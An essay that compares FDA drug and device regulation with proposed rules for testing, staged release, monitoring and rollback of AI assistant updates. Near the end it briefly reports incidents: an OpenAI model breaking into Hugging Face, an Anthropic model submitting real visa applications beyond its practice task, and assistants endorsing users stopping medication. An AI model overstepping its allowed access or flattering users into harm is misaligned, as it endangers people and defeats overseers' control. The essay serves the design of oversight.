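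Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the users who show signs of psychosis and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. If the true rate is 0.07%, it will flag about 0.156% of users, and nearly two-thirds of those flags will be false alarms. If the true rate doubles, the flagged share will rise by only 36%. To detect the doubling, a tester would need about 92,000 people per version, instead of the 33,600 needed with a perfect classifier. Detecting a 10% rise in the true rate would take 7.9 million people per version instead of 2.35 million.

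Adding more users will compensate for these errors only if the classifier makes them equally often with both versions. For example, a new version might repeat users' words more often, and the classifier might flag the repetition as a sign of delusion. If that raised the rate of false alarms from 0.1% to 0.11%, the flagged share would rise by about 6%. A test on 12 million people would then show a highly statistically significant increase in psychosis, even though none had occurred.

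To catch this, people who don't know which version they are reading should check a random sample of conversations from each group, including some that the classifier didn't flag. These reviewers will make mistakes too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. A tester could have two clinicians judge each conversation and ask a third when they disagree.

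### Testing on users

A large trial before release exposes people to the harm it is meant to detect. Suppose a new version would double the share of users who show signs of psychosis, and that each extra case is real. A test on 33,600 people would have a good chance of detecting the increase and would affect about 24 extra people in a week. A test on 1% of ChatGPT users would affect about 8,400 extra people, and a full release about 840,000. Testers should therefore start with the smallest group that can detect a large harm. If they find none, they can then test on millions of users to look for smaller harms.

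US federal rules on research with human subjects generally require drug companies to get an ethics board's approval and each participant's informed consent. AI developers usually need neither to run an A/B test. A user who accepted the terms of service years ago has not given informed consent to test a more flattering assistant.

Requiring consent makes sense for the few changes that need a full test, because these versions are legally classed as ones that might hurt people, and the users in the trial take that risk mainly for the benefit of everyone else. For minor updates, it seems odd to require consent for a test on 1% of users when the company could give everyone the same version without asking.

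Asking for consent adds little burden to a trial of loneliness or dependence, because participants have to agree to fill in questionnaires anyway. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the comparison between groups is still fair if researchers randomly assign the volunteers to versions. In a test that only counts events in logs, the developer could notify users and let them decline. It should do this before assigning them to a version, because otherwise people who dislike the new version will leave the group using it.

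Asking for consent needn't spoil the blinding. Researchers who run placebo trials tell every patient about both treatments and the known risks, but not which treatment that patient is getting. A developer could do the same with two versions of an assistant.

Children can't consent for themselves, so a trial that includes them would need a parent's agreement. The tester should also test the new version on simulated teenagers before enrolling any real ones. Someone who becomes psychotic during a trial may no longer be able to decide whether to stay in it, so the trial's plan should require the tester to record the event, move that person back to the old version and offer help.

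## Faster review routes and deadlines, and their record in medicine

A long trial can keep a better product from people who need it. Every extra week of testing for OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, would have left people in distress with a version that handled their conversations worse. The FDA faces the same problem with promising drugs for deadly diseases, and it has several faster review routes for them.

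### What each route relaxes

Some of these routes speed up a company's dealings with the agency, while others let the company sell a drug on weaker evidence. A company can use several routes for the same drug.

| Route | Which products qualify | What the FDA relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track | Drugs for serious conditions that existing treatments don't address well | Process: more meetings, and the company can submit its application in parts |
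| Breakthrough designation | Drugs for serious conditions whose early results in patients suggest a substantial improvement | Process: intensive advice from senior staff |
| Priority review | Drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition | Process: a target of six months for the review instead of ten |
| Accelerated approval | Drugs for serious conditions that offer an advantage over existing treatments | Evidence: a surrogate endpoint is enough at first |
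| Emergency use authorisation | Products for a declared emergency with no adequate approved alternative | Both: the product only has to be one that "may be effective" |

Under accelerated approval, the surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the company must run confirmatory trials afterwards. Besides relying on a surrogate, many of the first trials are small and have no control group, as Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) note in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*.

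An emergency authorisation is temporary. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. It revoked the authorisation 11 weeks later, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work.

### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a still faster process, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. The agency aimed to decide on a drug with a voucher within one or two months, compared with six or more under its other priority programmes, according to its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. The standards for approval stayed the same. When the FDA awarded the first nine vouchers that October, it reserved the right to take longer than its target.

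To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, which included affordability and moving production to the United States. Those two goals may be worthwhile, but meeting them doesn't make a one-month review any safer.

By November 2026, 22 drugs had received vouchers and 12 of those had won approval, several at least eight months sooner than usual (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Eight months is 5–7% of the nine and a half to fourteen years that a drug typically takes to get from laboratory to approval, and most of that time is spent producing the evidence.

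The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, though the health department says the pilot is continuing. Critics had accused the FDA of favouring companies that met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. In *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026), health policy professor Holly Fernandez Lynch called the programme "the worst of both worlds" because it risked political influence and many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast routes. A letter published by CSPI (2026), a consumer group, made a similar complaint about politics and called the review times dangerous. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The first approval under the programme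 came in December 2025, so it's too early to know whether the reviewers missed safety problems.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the FDA's move from two pivotal trials (the main trials behind an approval) to one. They noted that since 1997 the law had let the agency accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In July, RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reported that the acting commissioner had retreated from some of Makary's announcements. But by then the FDA had put the shift to one trial into nonbinding draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

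The confirmatory evidence can include trials in a related disease or of similar drugs. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The agency might still ask for one if the drug affects a "labile, short-term, or surrogate outcome" (Prasad and Makary's article, quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*).

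A second trial mainly protects against luck. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in one trial, or one in 40. Its chance of succeeding in two independent trials is 0.025², or one in 1,600. The effect on patients depends on how many of the drugs in testing work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and a drug that works has a 90% chance of succeeding in each trial:

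| Drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | One | 90 | 22 or 23 | 20% |
| 100 of 1,000 | Two | 81 | About 1 | 0.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | One | 450 | 12 or 13 | 2.7% |

One trial may therefore be enough for a drug that closely resembles several successful ones, but it is a poor test of one that is unlikely to work. According to the draft guidance, the usual threshold may be too loose for such a drug. A regulator could likewise ask for an assistant's scripted tests to be repeated whenever a result is surprising.

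### What happened to drugs approved early

A 2024 study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined cancer drugs that received accelerated approval. Among the approvals from 2013 to 2017, 46 uses had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 43% of these uses (The ASCO Post, *Fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years*). Trials had shown neither benefit for another 41%, and results for the remaining 15% weren't available yet (Maestro Database, *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval*, 2024).

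The FDA left some drugs on the market that had failed to show a benefit. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22% of the 46 uses had left the market and 15% still had trials under way, which leaves about 29 with regular approval. Only 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, so at least nine received regular approval without one. The FDA often accepts a surrogate measure for regular approval too, such as a longer time before the tumour grows.

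Some of these drugs may help patients in ways the trials didn't show. Patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which makes any difference in survival harder to see. Many trials also don't report quality of life. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials and found quality-of-life results for 35. But OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* notes that Liu and colleagues relied on published results, which may have led them to overestimate the benefits.

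Early access has also benefited many patients. Naci and colleagues estimate that 178,708 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, received cancer drugs early because of accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 17% of them took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and 45% took one shown to extend life. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months per patient, and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion.

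Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of those extra years. A regulator that abolished the fast route would have lost those years, and it couldn't have known beforehand which three approvals to keep. But this is a reason to have a fast route where a few successes can do enormous good. It's hard to think of a personality update to an assistant that could do as much good by arriving three months sooner.

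### Late trials and slow withdrawals

The FDA gives companies years to confirm the benefit of a drug that receives accelerated approval. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* looked at 38 drugs approved this way between 2012 and 2017 and found that the FDA had allowed a median of 49 months for the confirmatory trials. Sixteen of the drugs hadn't yet received regular approval. Companies hadn't completed the trials for nine of those, and the trials for another three had ended without reported results.

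A company that expects poor results from a confirmatory trial has little reason to finish it quickly, because it can sell the drug in the meantime. Among the 102 confirmatory trials, drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.2 years to move from accelerated to full approval, compared with 3.7 years for the others. The difference is consistent with this incentive, but trials of drugs that clearly work may also produce results sooner.

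A drug with accelerated approval can stay on sale for years even after its confirmatory trial fails. In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for women at risk of giving birth prematurely. Makena had reduced births before 37 weeks in a trial of 463 women, and the agency accepted this as a surrogate for healthier babies. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women and found in 2019 that Makena neither prevented premature births nor improved the babies' health. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it in October 2020, but the company fought the proposal, and the agency didn't hold a hearing until October 2022. It withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after the failed trial and 12 years after the drug went on sale.

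The AI Now Institute found that the FDA is significantly less able to act once a product is on the market, and has a significantly weaker record of doing so. The agency has to build a case while the company keeps selling the product.

Congress tried to fix this in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report their progress every six months. A shorter procedure also replaces the kind of hearing that delayed the Makena decision. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the changes let the agency withdraw such drugs "more quickly".

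The FDA first used the shorter procedure in February 2024 to withdraw Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, three years after approving it. That was an easy case, because the maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States. A month later the FDA declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said the only obstacle was that its confirmatory trials hadn't enrolled enough patients. The second power will probably matter more, because the FDA can use it while the company still needs approval.

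AACR also reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the figures for recent approvals include only the quick withdrawals. A drug approved in 2017 could not have taken ten years to be withdrawn by 2024.

### Deadlines for the regulator

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA has committed to target dates. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published a study of these deadlines with Zucker and Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Few drugs are withdrawn for safety, so the estimate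 was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff disputed the data and said their own analysis didn't support the finding. Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longest to review, and those drugs would have had more safety problems whatever the deadline. Drugs approved just after the deadline help to test this, because their reviews also took a long time. In 2012, Carpenter and different co-authors used richer data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines were cutting short the last stage of deliberation.

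This research is observational and comes largely from one group, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible. A reviewer who still has a concern two days before the deadline must either approve the drug or explain a missed target to the people who pay the fees. A rule for AI assistants could avoid some of this pressure by automatically giving the tester an extension, for example two weeks, when a result is unclear.

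### When a deadline passes without a decision

A law also has to settle what happens if the regulator does nothing. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days of an application to begin human trials, the company may start them. But if the FDA misses its target date for deciding on a marketing application, the company still can't sell the drug.

Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. The American distributor of thalidomide, a sedative, applied in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. If she had been too busy to reply, the company could have started selling the drug that winter. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved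 it.

The choice matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose it can review 30 AI releases a year and receives 45. If it allows any release that it hasn't rejected by the deadline, 15 will reach the public each year without a review. If every release has to wait for an answer, the backlog will grow by 15 a year, and after two years a new application will wait a year, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model.

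A testing rule can combine the two. The developer could not release a version without a result from the outside tester. Once a version had passed every test, the developer could release it after five working days unless the regulator found a fault in the testing. An overworked regulator would then not let untested versions through or delay those that had passed.

### Recalls of devices that had no clinical trial

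If lighter review lets more dangerous products through, devices reviewed that way should be recalled more often. In 2011, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen counted 113 recalls of the most serious kind between 2005 and 2009. Of the recalled devices, 80 came through the lighter 510(k) route and 21 through the stricter premarket approval.

But many more devices use 510(k). The Institute of Medicine's figures imply that, of the devices listed between 2002 and 2007, roughly 15,500 came through that route and 500 through premarket approval. Dividing the recalls by these totals gives about five serious recalls per 1,000 devices for 510(k) and 42 per 1,000 for premarket approval. These rates are crude because the two sources cover different years, but they suggest that devices with premarket approval had a higher rate of serious recalls, despite having fewer in total.

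Recall figures don't show that strict review makes devices dangerous, because premarket approval covers products such as implanted defibrillators, which can kill a patient when they fail. To learn whether clinical testing prevents recalls, researchers would have to compare similar devices that did and didn't go through it.

In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls. Investors may push these companies to launch too early, or their products may have more users who find faults.

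Recall rates would be an even worse guide to the safety of AI assistants. A software recall often means an update rather than removal from the market, and developers of assistants routinely fix faults without calling the fixes recalls. A company that looked harder for faults would also have more to report.

### A fast lane for assistants

Fast track and breakthrough designation save time without weakening the evidence, and AI developers and regulators should try similar methods first. They can agree on the tests while the model is still training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and the tester can send each result as soon as it is ready. These steps should be enough for most updates.

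A few updates will have a good claim to go out before a 90-day trial ends. A fast lane for them could have these rules:

| Decision | Rule for an assistant | Experience in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Updates that fix a documented danger in the current version | Vouchers also rewarded low prices and domestic production |
| What the developer must show first | Passes on all the scripted tests, and a clear improvement on the danger | Accelerated approval often rests on small trials with no control group |
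| What can wait | The trial of loneliness and dependence, with everyone enrolled before release | Many confirmatory trials ran late |
| Deadline | 104 days after release: 90 for the trial and 14 for the analysis | The FDA allowed a median of 49 months |
| If the result is bad or missing | Permission expires | Makena stayed on sale for four years after its trial failed |

Expiry is the most important of these rules because it penalizes the developer for delay. Suppose a fast-lane update would eventually make 1% of an assistant's 100 million users dependent on it. At the pace in the earlier slow-harm example, about 575,000 people would be dependent by day 104. If withdrawal took a year, the number would be about 980,000.

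Even 575,000 is a lot of people to harm with an update meant to protect users. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, and a fast lane could likewise allow the new version only in conversations where the danger arises, such as those with users who seem suicidal. If 1% of users had such conversations, and those users were no more prone to dependence than anyone else, the number harmed would fall from 575,000 to 5,750. But people in distress may well be more prone to dependence, so the trial would have to include enough of them to find out.

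When permission for an unconfirmed version expires, the developer would normally have to restore the last fully tested version, which still has the original danger. The regulator could allow one 30-day extension if it published its reasons for thinking the older version is worse. Without a limit on extensions, developers could keep an unconfirmed version in use indefinitely by citing the older version's faults.

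A developer may replace the version before day 104, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, so the duty to finish the trial has to carry over to the successor. A bad result should count against the successor unless the developer shows it has removed the cause.

Without some limit, most updates would go through the faster review route. About two-thirds of the novel drugs that the FDA approved in 2023 had used at least one of its expedited programmes. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that new drugs had most often been approved on the basis of one study since 2017, long before the agency made a single trial the default. Companies want the faster route when a rival has used it, and patients waiting for a drug add to the pressure, while few people campaign for slower review. Developers of assistants could easily qualify on paper, since almost any update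 can be described as a fix for something.

The law could limit each developer to one unconfirmed release at a time. At 104 days each, that allows at most three a year without extensions, which is still nearly half of the seven full tests in the earlier example of a developer's year. A legislature that wanted to keep the route exceptional could allow one a year and bar a developer that missed a deadline from using it for the next two years.

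## Monitoring after release, and withdrawing a product

Trials leave out many kinds of patient and rarely last more than a few years, so doctors discover some harms only after a drug is in wide use. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one safety event, the first a median of 4.2 years after approval. The FDA nearly always left the product on sale and warned doctors about it. Of the 123 events, 61 were new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label), 59 were safety alerts and three were withdrawals.

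Psychiatric products had 3.8 times as many events as others, and those with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many. Products that the FDA approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many, so a different research group's results give some support to Carpenter's findings about deadlines. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 more recent cancer drugs, at a median of 2.2 years. That overall figure is higher, but the study also counted ordinary new warnings, so the two figures aren't comparable.

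### Reports of suspected harm

An adverse event report is often the first sign of a safety problem. Doctors and patients who suspect that a drug caused harm can send a report to the FDA, and manufacturers must pass on certain reports they receive. The FDA long kept drug reports in one database, FAERS, and device reports in another, MAUDE. In March 2026 it launched a single system, AEMS, to replace these and five other databases, which together took in about six million reports a year. FAERS moved first, and MAUDE was due to follow by the end of May. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

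FDA staff search the reports for clusters, such as several cases of the same unusual injury among people taking the same drug. This works best when the injury is rare in people who don't take the drug. If an elderly patient has a heart attack, her doctor may see no reason to suspect her painkiller.

Most harmful side effects of drugs are never reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies in which researchers searched thoroughly for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. The figure was between 82% and 98% in the middle half of the studies, so a regulator might have to multiply the number of reports by about 6 or by 50 to estimate the true number of cases.

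Manufacturers often report problems with medical devices late. They generally have 30 days to report a death, serious injury or malfunction after they learn of it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from September 2019 to December 2022. About 71% arrived on time and 13.5% arrived late, two-thirds of those by more than five months. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, but are included in the headline figure of 1.2 million late reports. The late reports covered 1,004 deaths, and three manufacturers filed more than half of these reports. Where the dates were usable, makers of the riskiest devices were late with 22.4% of reports, compared with 6.9% for the least risky.

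### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the reports to calculate how often a device causes harm, compare devices or track changes over time. One reason is that the database doesn't record how many people use each device.

The same problem would arise with AI assistants. Suppose 400 people report that assistant A encouraged a delusion, and 100 people report the same about assistant B. If A has 200 million users and B has 10 million, B has five times as many reports per user.

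Even a correct rate doesn't show what caused the harm. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 270 of an assistant's 100 million users would die by suicide every week even if the assistant had no effect on anyone. If a regulator received 30 reports of such deaths in the week after an update, it couldn't tell whether the update had caused any of them without knowing how many similar people had died while using the old version. News stories about chatbots and suicide make this harder, because they can prompt people to report older cases.

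The law firm Morgan Lewis expects easier access to the FDA's data to cause more mistakes of this kind. Its *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that AEMS lets anyone chart and compare reports, and advises companies to prepare for people taking the data out of context.

Reports are still the best way to learn about a harm that nobody thought to measure. A report about an assistant could also be more useful than one about a pacemaker, because the user could attach the conversation and the software could add the version number. A testing rule should therefore require a reporting channel, with reports used to decide what to investigate rather than to judge whether a version is safe.

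### Vioxx, from first signal to withdrawal

Vioxx was a painkiller made by Merck. Patients worldwide took it for more than four years after a trial had shown a possible danger to the heart. Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, gave the Senate much of this chronology in 2004:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives the results of VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients: heart attacks in 0.5% of those on Vioxx, against 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller |
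| February 2001 | The FDA's outside advisers discuss the results |
| April 2002 | The FDA adds the heart risk to the label |
| August 2004 | An FDA scientist, David Graham, presents a study of health records that links high doses to heart attacks |
| 28 September 2004 | Merck tells the FDA that it will withdraw Vioxx, because a long trial has found more heart attacks and strokes than with a placebo |
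| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx worldwide |

About 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in trials before approval, more than three times the number that ICH E1 recommends. Kweder said those trials had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes, but Graham said in his Senate testimony that one of them had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

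The FDA acted slowly partly because VIGOR compared Vioxx only with naproxen. The result could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and Merck preferred the second explanation. A placebo group would have helped settle the question, but it would have left patients with rheumatoid arthritis in pain.

Pooling the results of other trials could have helped, but nobody had done so at the time. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled trials that had finished by the end of 2000 and found that patients on rofecoxib (Vioxx) had 2.3 times the risk of heart attack. The result was much the same whether the drug was compared with naproxen, a different painkiller or a placebo. According to HealthDay, another pooled analysis, limited to trials with a placebo group, found about twice the rate of deaths and cardiovascular events using data up to December 2000.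 With data up to September 2004, the increase was 43%. Early estimates can exaggerate a real harm, but waiting for a precise figure would have delayed a regulator by nearly four years.

Graham estimated that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. The estimate is rough because he applied the risks from two trials to everyone who took the drug. His own study of health records implied about 28,000.

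He blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do about it after its release, and the drug safety staff had no power to act alone. He also objected that the FDA treated a drug as safe until it was 95% certain of harm, and remarked that most people would take an umbrella if there was an 80% chance of rain. Kweder maintained that the agency had worked "actively and vigorously" with Merck to measure the risk. Both accounts may be true, since an agency can spend years measuring a risk while people keep taking the drug.

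### Health records and required studies

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to look for harms actively instead of waiting for reports. The result was Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems that keep their own records in a common format. When the FDA sends a query, they run it on their data and return the totals. According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), the network covered 128.7 million people in April 2024. Unlike adverse event reports, the records show how many patients took each drug, so the FDA can calculate rates of harm and compare them across drugs.

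The FDA often uses Sentinel to follow up a report. For example, a doctor reported that an infant taking nadolol, a beta blocker, had developed dangerously low blood sugar. The FDA used Sentinel to estimate how often this happened to children taking beta blockers, and then approved a warning on the drugs' labels.

Such a system might have detected the harm from Vioxx (rofecoxib) sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used British health records and found a statistically significant increase in heart attacks, strokes and heart failure with only the first two years of data. A second method needed three years. However, the researchers already knew which harms to look for, while the FDA would have had to choose them from many possibilities.

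The FDA's Sentinel system relies mainly on insurance claims, which contain few clinical details. Between 2016 and 2024, the FDA judged the system insufficient for more than half of the safety concerns the agency considered. Claims would be an even poorer source of data on harms from AI assistants because loneliness, unlike a heart attack, doesn't produce a hospital bill.

When reports and Sentinel can't answer a question about a drug's safety, the FDA can require the company to run an observational study, or a trial if an observational study wouldn't be enough. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new products approved between 2009 and 2012 came with at least one requirement of some kind. Such studies can measure things that nobody records routinely, but they take years.

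### Staged release with a control group

After a drug goes on sale, doctors decide who takes it, so researchers have to guess how its users differ from other patients. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing at random which users get a new version. A testing rule could require the following steps:

1. Give the new version to a random 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and keep the rest on the old version as a control group.
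2. Register the harms to count, the length of each stage and the stopping boundary before the release begins.
3. Compare the two groups every day.
4. If the difference crosses the boundary, restore the old version for everyone.
5. Publish the number of people and the number of cases in each group, whatever the result.

The stopping boundary is the difference at which the developer has to stop. It must be strict enough to account for daily checks. Statisticians call this a sequential test.

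Setting the threshold for withdrawal in advance also takes the decision away from the people who approved the release. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers had to decide when complaints about GPT-4o justified a rollback. They acted quickly, but another company might keep waiting for more data, as the FDA did for years with Vioxx.

### How many people a defect reaches

Suppose an assistant has 100 million weekly users. Each week, 20 in every 100,000 users have a conversation in which the current version endorses a plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A faulty update raises the number to 25. The tester compares users of the two versions once a day for ten days, using a 1% significance threshold each time to keep the total chance of a false alarm near 5%.

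At the 1% stage, one million people have the new version. If it were no worse than the old one, it would produce about 29 cases on the first day and 200 by the end of the seventh. The boundary is 43 cases after one day and 237 after seven. The faulty version will produce about 36 cases after one day and 250 after seven, so it will probably stay below the boundary on the first day and cross it by the seventh.

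The next table compares this with giving the update to 10% or 100% of users straight away. It shows when the tester has at least an 80% chance of having caught the fault, then adds one day to read a sample of the conversations and one day to restore the old version.

| Users given the update | Compared with | Fault caught by | Old version back by | User-weeks on the faulty version | Extra cases |
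|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (1%) | The other 99% | Day 7 | Day 9 | 1.3 million | 64 |
| 10 million (10%) | The other 90% | Day 1 | Day 3 | 4.3 million | 214 |
| 100 million (100%) | Earlier weeks | Day 14 | Day 16 | 229 million | 11,400 |

A fault takes longest to catch in a full release, even though a full release produces the most data, because no users are left on the old version for comparison. The developer sees a 25% rise but can't tell whether it came from the update or from an outside event, such as a celebrity coming off antidepressants. If such events typically move the weekly total up or down by 10%, as assumed in the table, it takes two weeks to be reasonably sure. Keeping 1% of users on the old version would make it possible to catch the fault by day 8 and reduce the extra cases to about 7,100.

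Starting at 10% of users catches this fault sooner than starting at 1%, but harms more people. Smaller faults require the larger stage. If the update raised the rate only from 20 to 22, the tester would need about six weeks to catch it at 1% but only five days at 10%. A developer could therefore spend ten days at 1% and ten days at 10%, then release the update to everyone. For each type of harm the developer counted, this procedure would wrongly stop about one harmless update in 20.

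That is acceptable when a false alarm delays a release by only a few days. A rule could even require less evidence to pause a release than to reject the version, which would partly answer Graham's complaint about the FDA's demand for certainty.

Twenty days is too short to detect dependence that takes months to develop. For a major change, such as a new memory feature, the developer could leave a small control group on the old version for a few more months, provided that version has no serious fault.

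### What exists now

Developers already monitor their products. OpenAI, for instance, measures sycophancy in live conversations. But the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require a control group or a stopping boundary for everyday harms.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the incident reporting provisions of all three states. New York has one of the shorter deadlines, requiring developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours from January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If an assistant talks a user out of taking his medicine, the developer might have nothing to report, because the assistant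 is under control in the ordinary sense.

Even a serious security breach can fall below the reporting threshold. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident didn't have to be reported, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

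The public often learns of incidents months later. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process. But companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

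Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect cases mainly from news reports, so they contain mostly events that journalists considered newsworthy. They can show that a kind of harm exists but not how often it occurs, because, like MAUDE, they don't record how much each product is used.

Outside researchers could monitor models better with access to conversation logs, but developers rarely grant it, partly because the logs contain people's secrets. Researchers often rely instead on conversations donated by users, who may have less to hide than others. A compromise would be to follow Sentinel's approach. A regulator could send each developer the same question, such as how many users in distress the assistant had referred to a crisis line, and the developer could answer from its own logs, returning only the totals. An auditor would have to check some of the answers because developers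 would be reporting on themselves, whereas an insurer in Sentinel has no particular reason to protect a drug's reputation.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Notes that a faulty version saved to the assistant's memory remain after the developer restores an earlier version. If the faulty version praised a user's plan to stop taking lithium and saved a note that he "has decided to live without medication", the restored version may read that note and treat the matter as settled. Developers should therefore label each note with the version that wrote it, so that they can review or delete the faulty version's notes after a rollback.

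A developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights. It can release a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it, and some will prefer it because of the fault. Matias and Zhang report that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer could have switched the worm off. This is a strong reason to require more evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it updates a model on its own servers. The law could also require companies that offer an open model to the public to stop serving a version with a known fault.

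Users can also become attached to a version. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested in August 2025, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that may still have been hundreds of thousands of people. Some would have felt they were losing a friend, and the loss was probably hardest on the most dependent users.

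Drug regulators have had to deal with patients who want a dangerous product back. In 2000, the FDA had Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, taken off the market because it could cut off the blood supply to the bowel. Many patients said nothing else had worked for them, and in 2002 the agency allowed it back with restrictions. Years later, data from Sentinel showed that the complication was about as common as stated on the label, which helped the FDA decide it could drop the drug's special safety programme.

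A developer could similarly keep an old model available to a few users with a good reason to need it, and monitor them more closely. That would be a poor solution if the model's fault was that people became dependent on it. In that case, unless the danger is urgent, the developer could withdraw the model in stages too. It could move a random 1% of its users to the new version, ask both groups how they are doing over the next few weeks, and improve the support it offers before moving everyone else.

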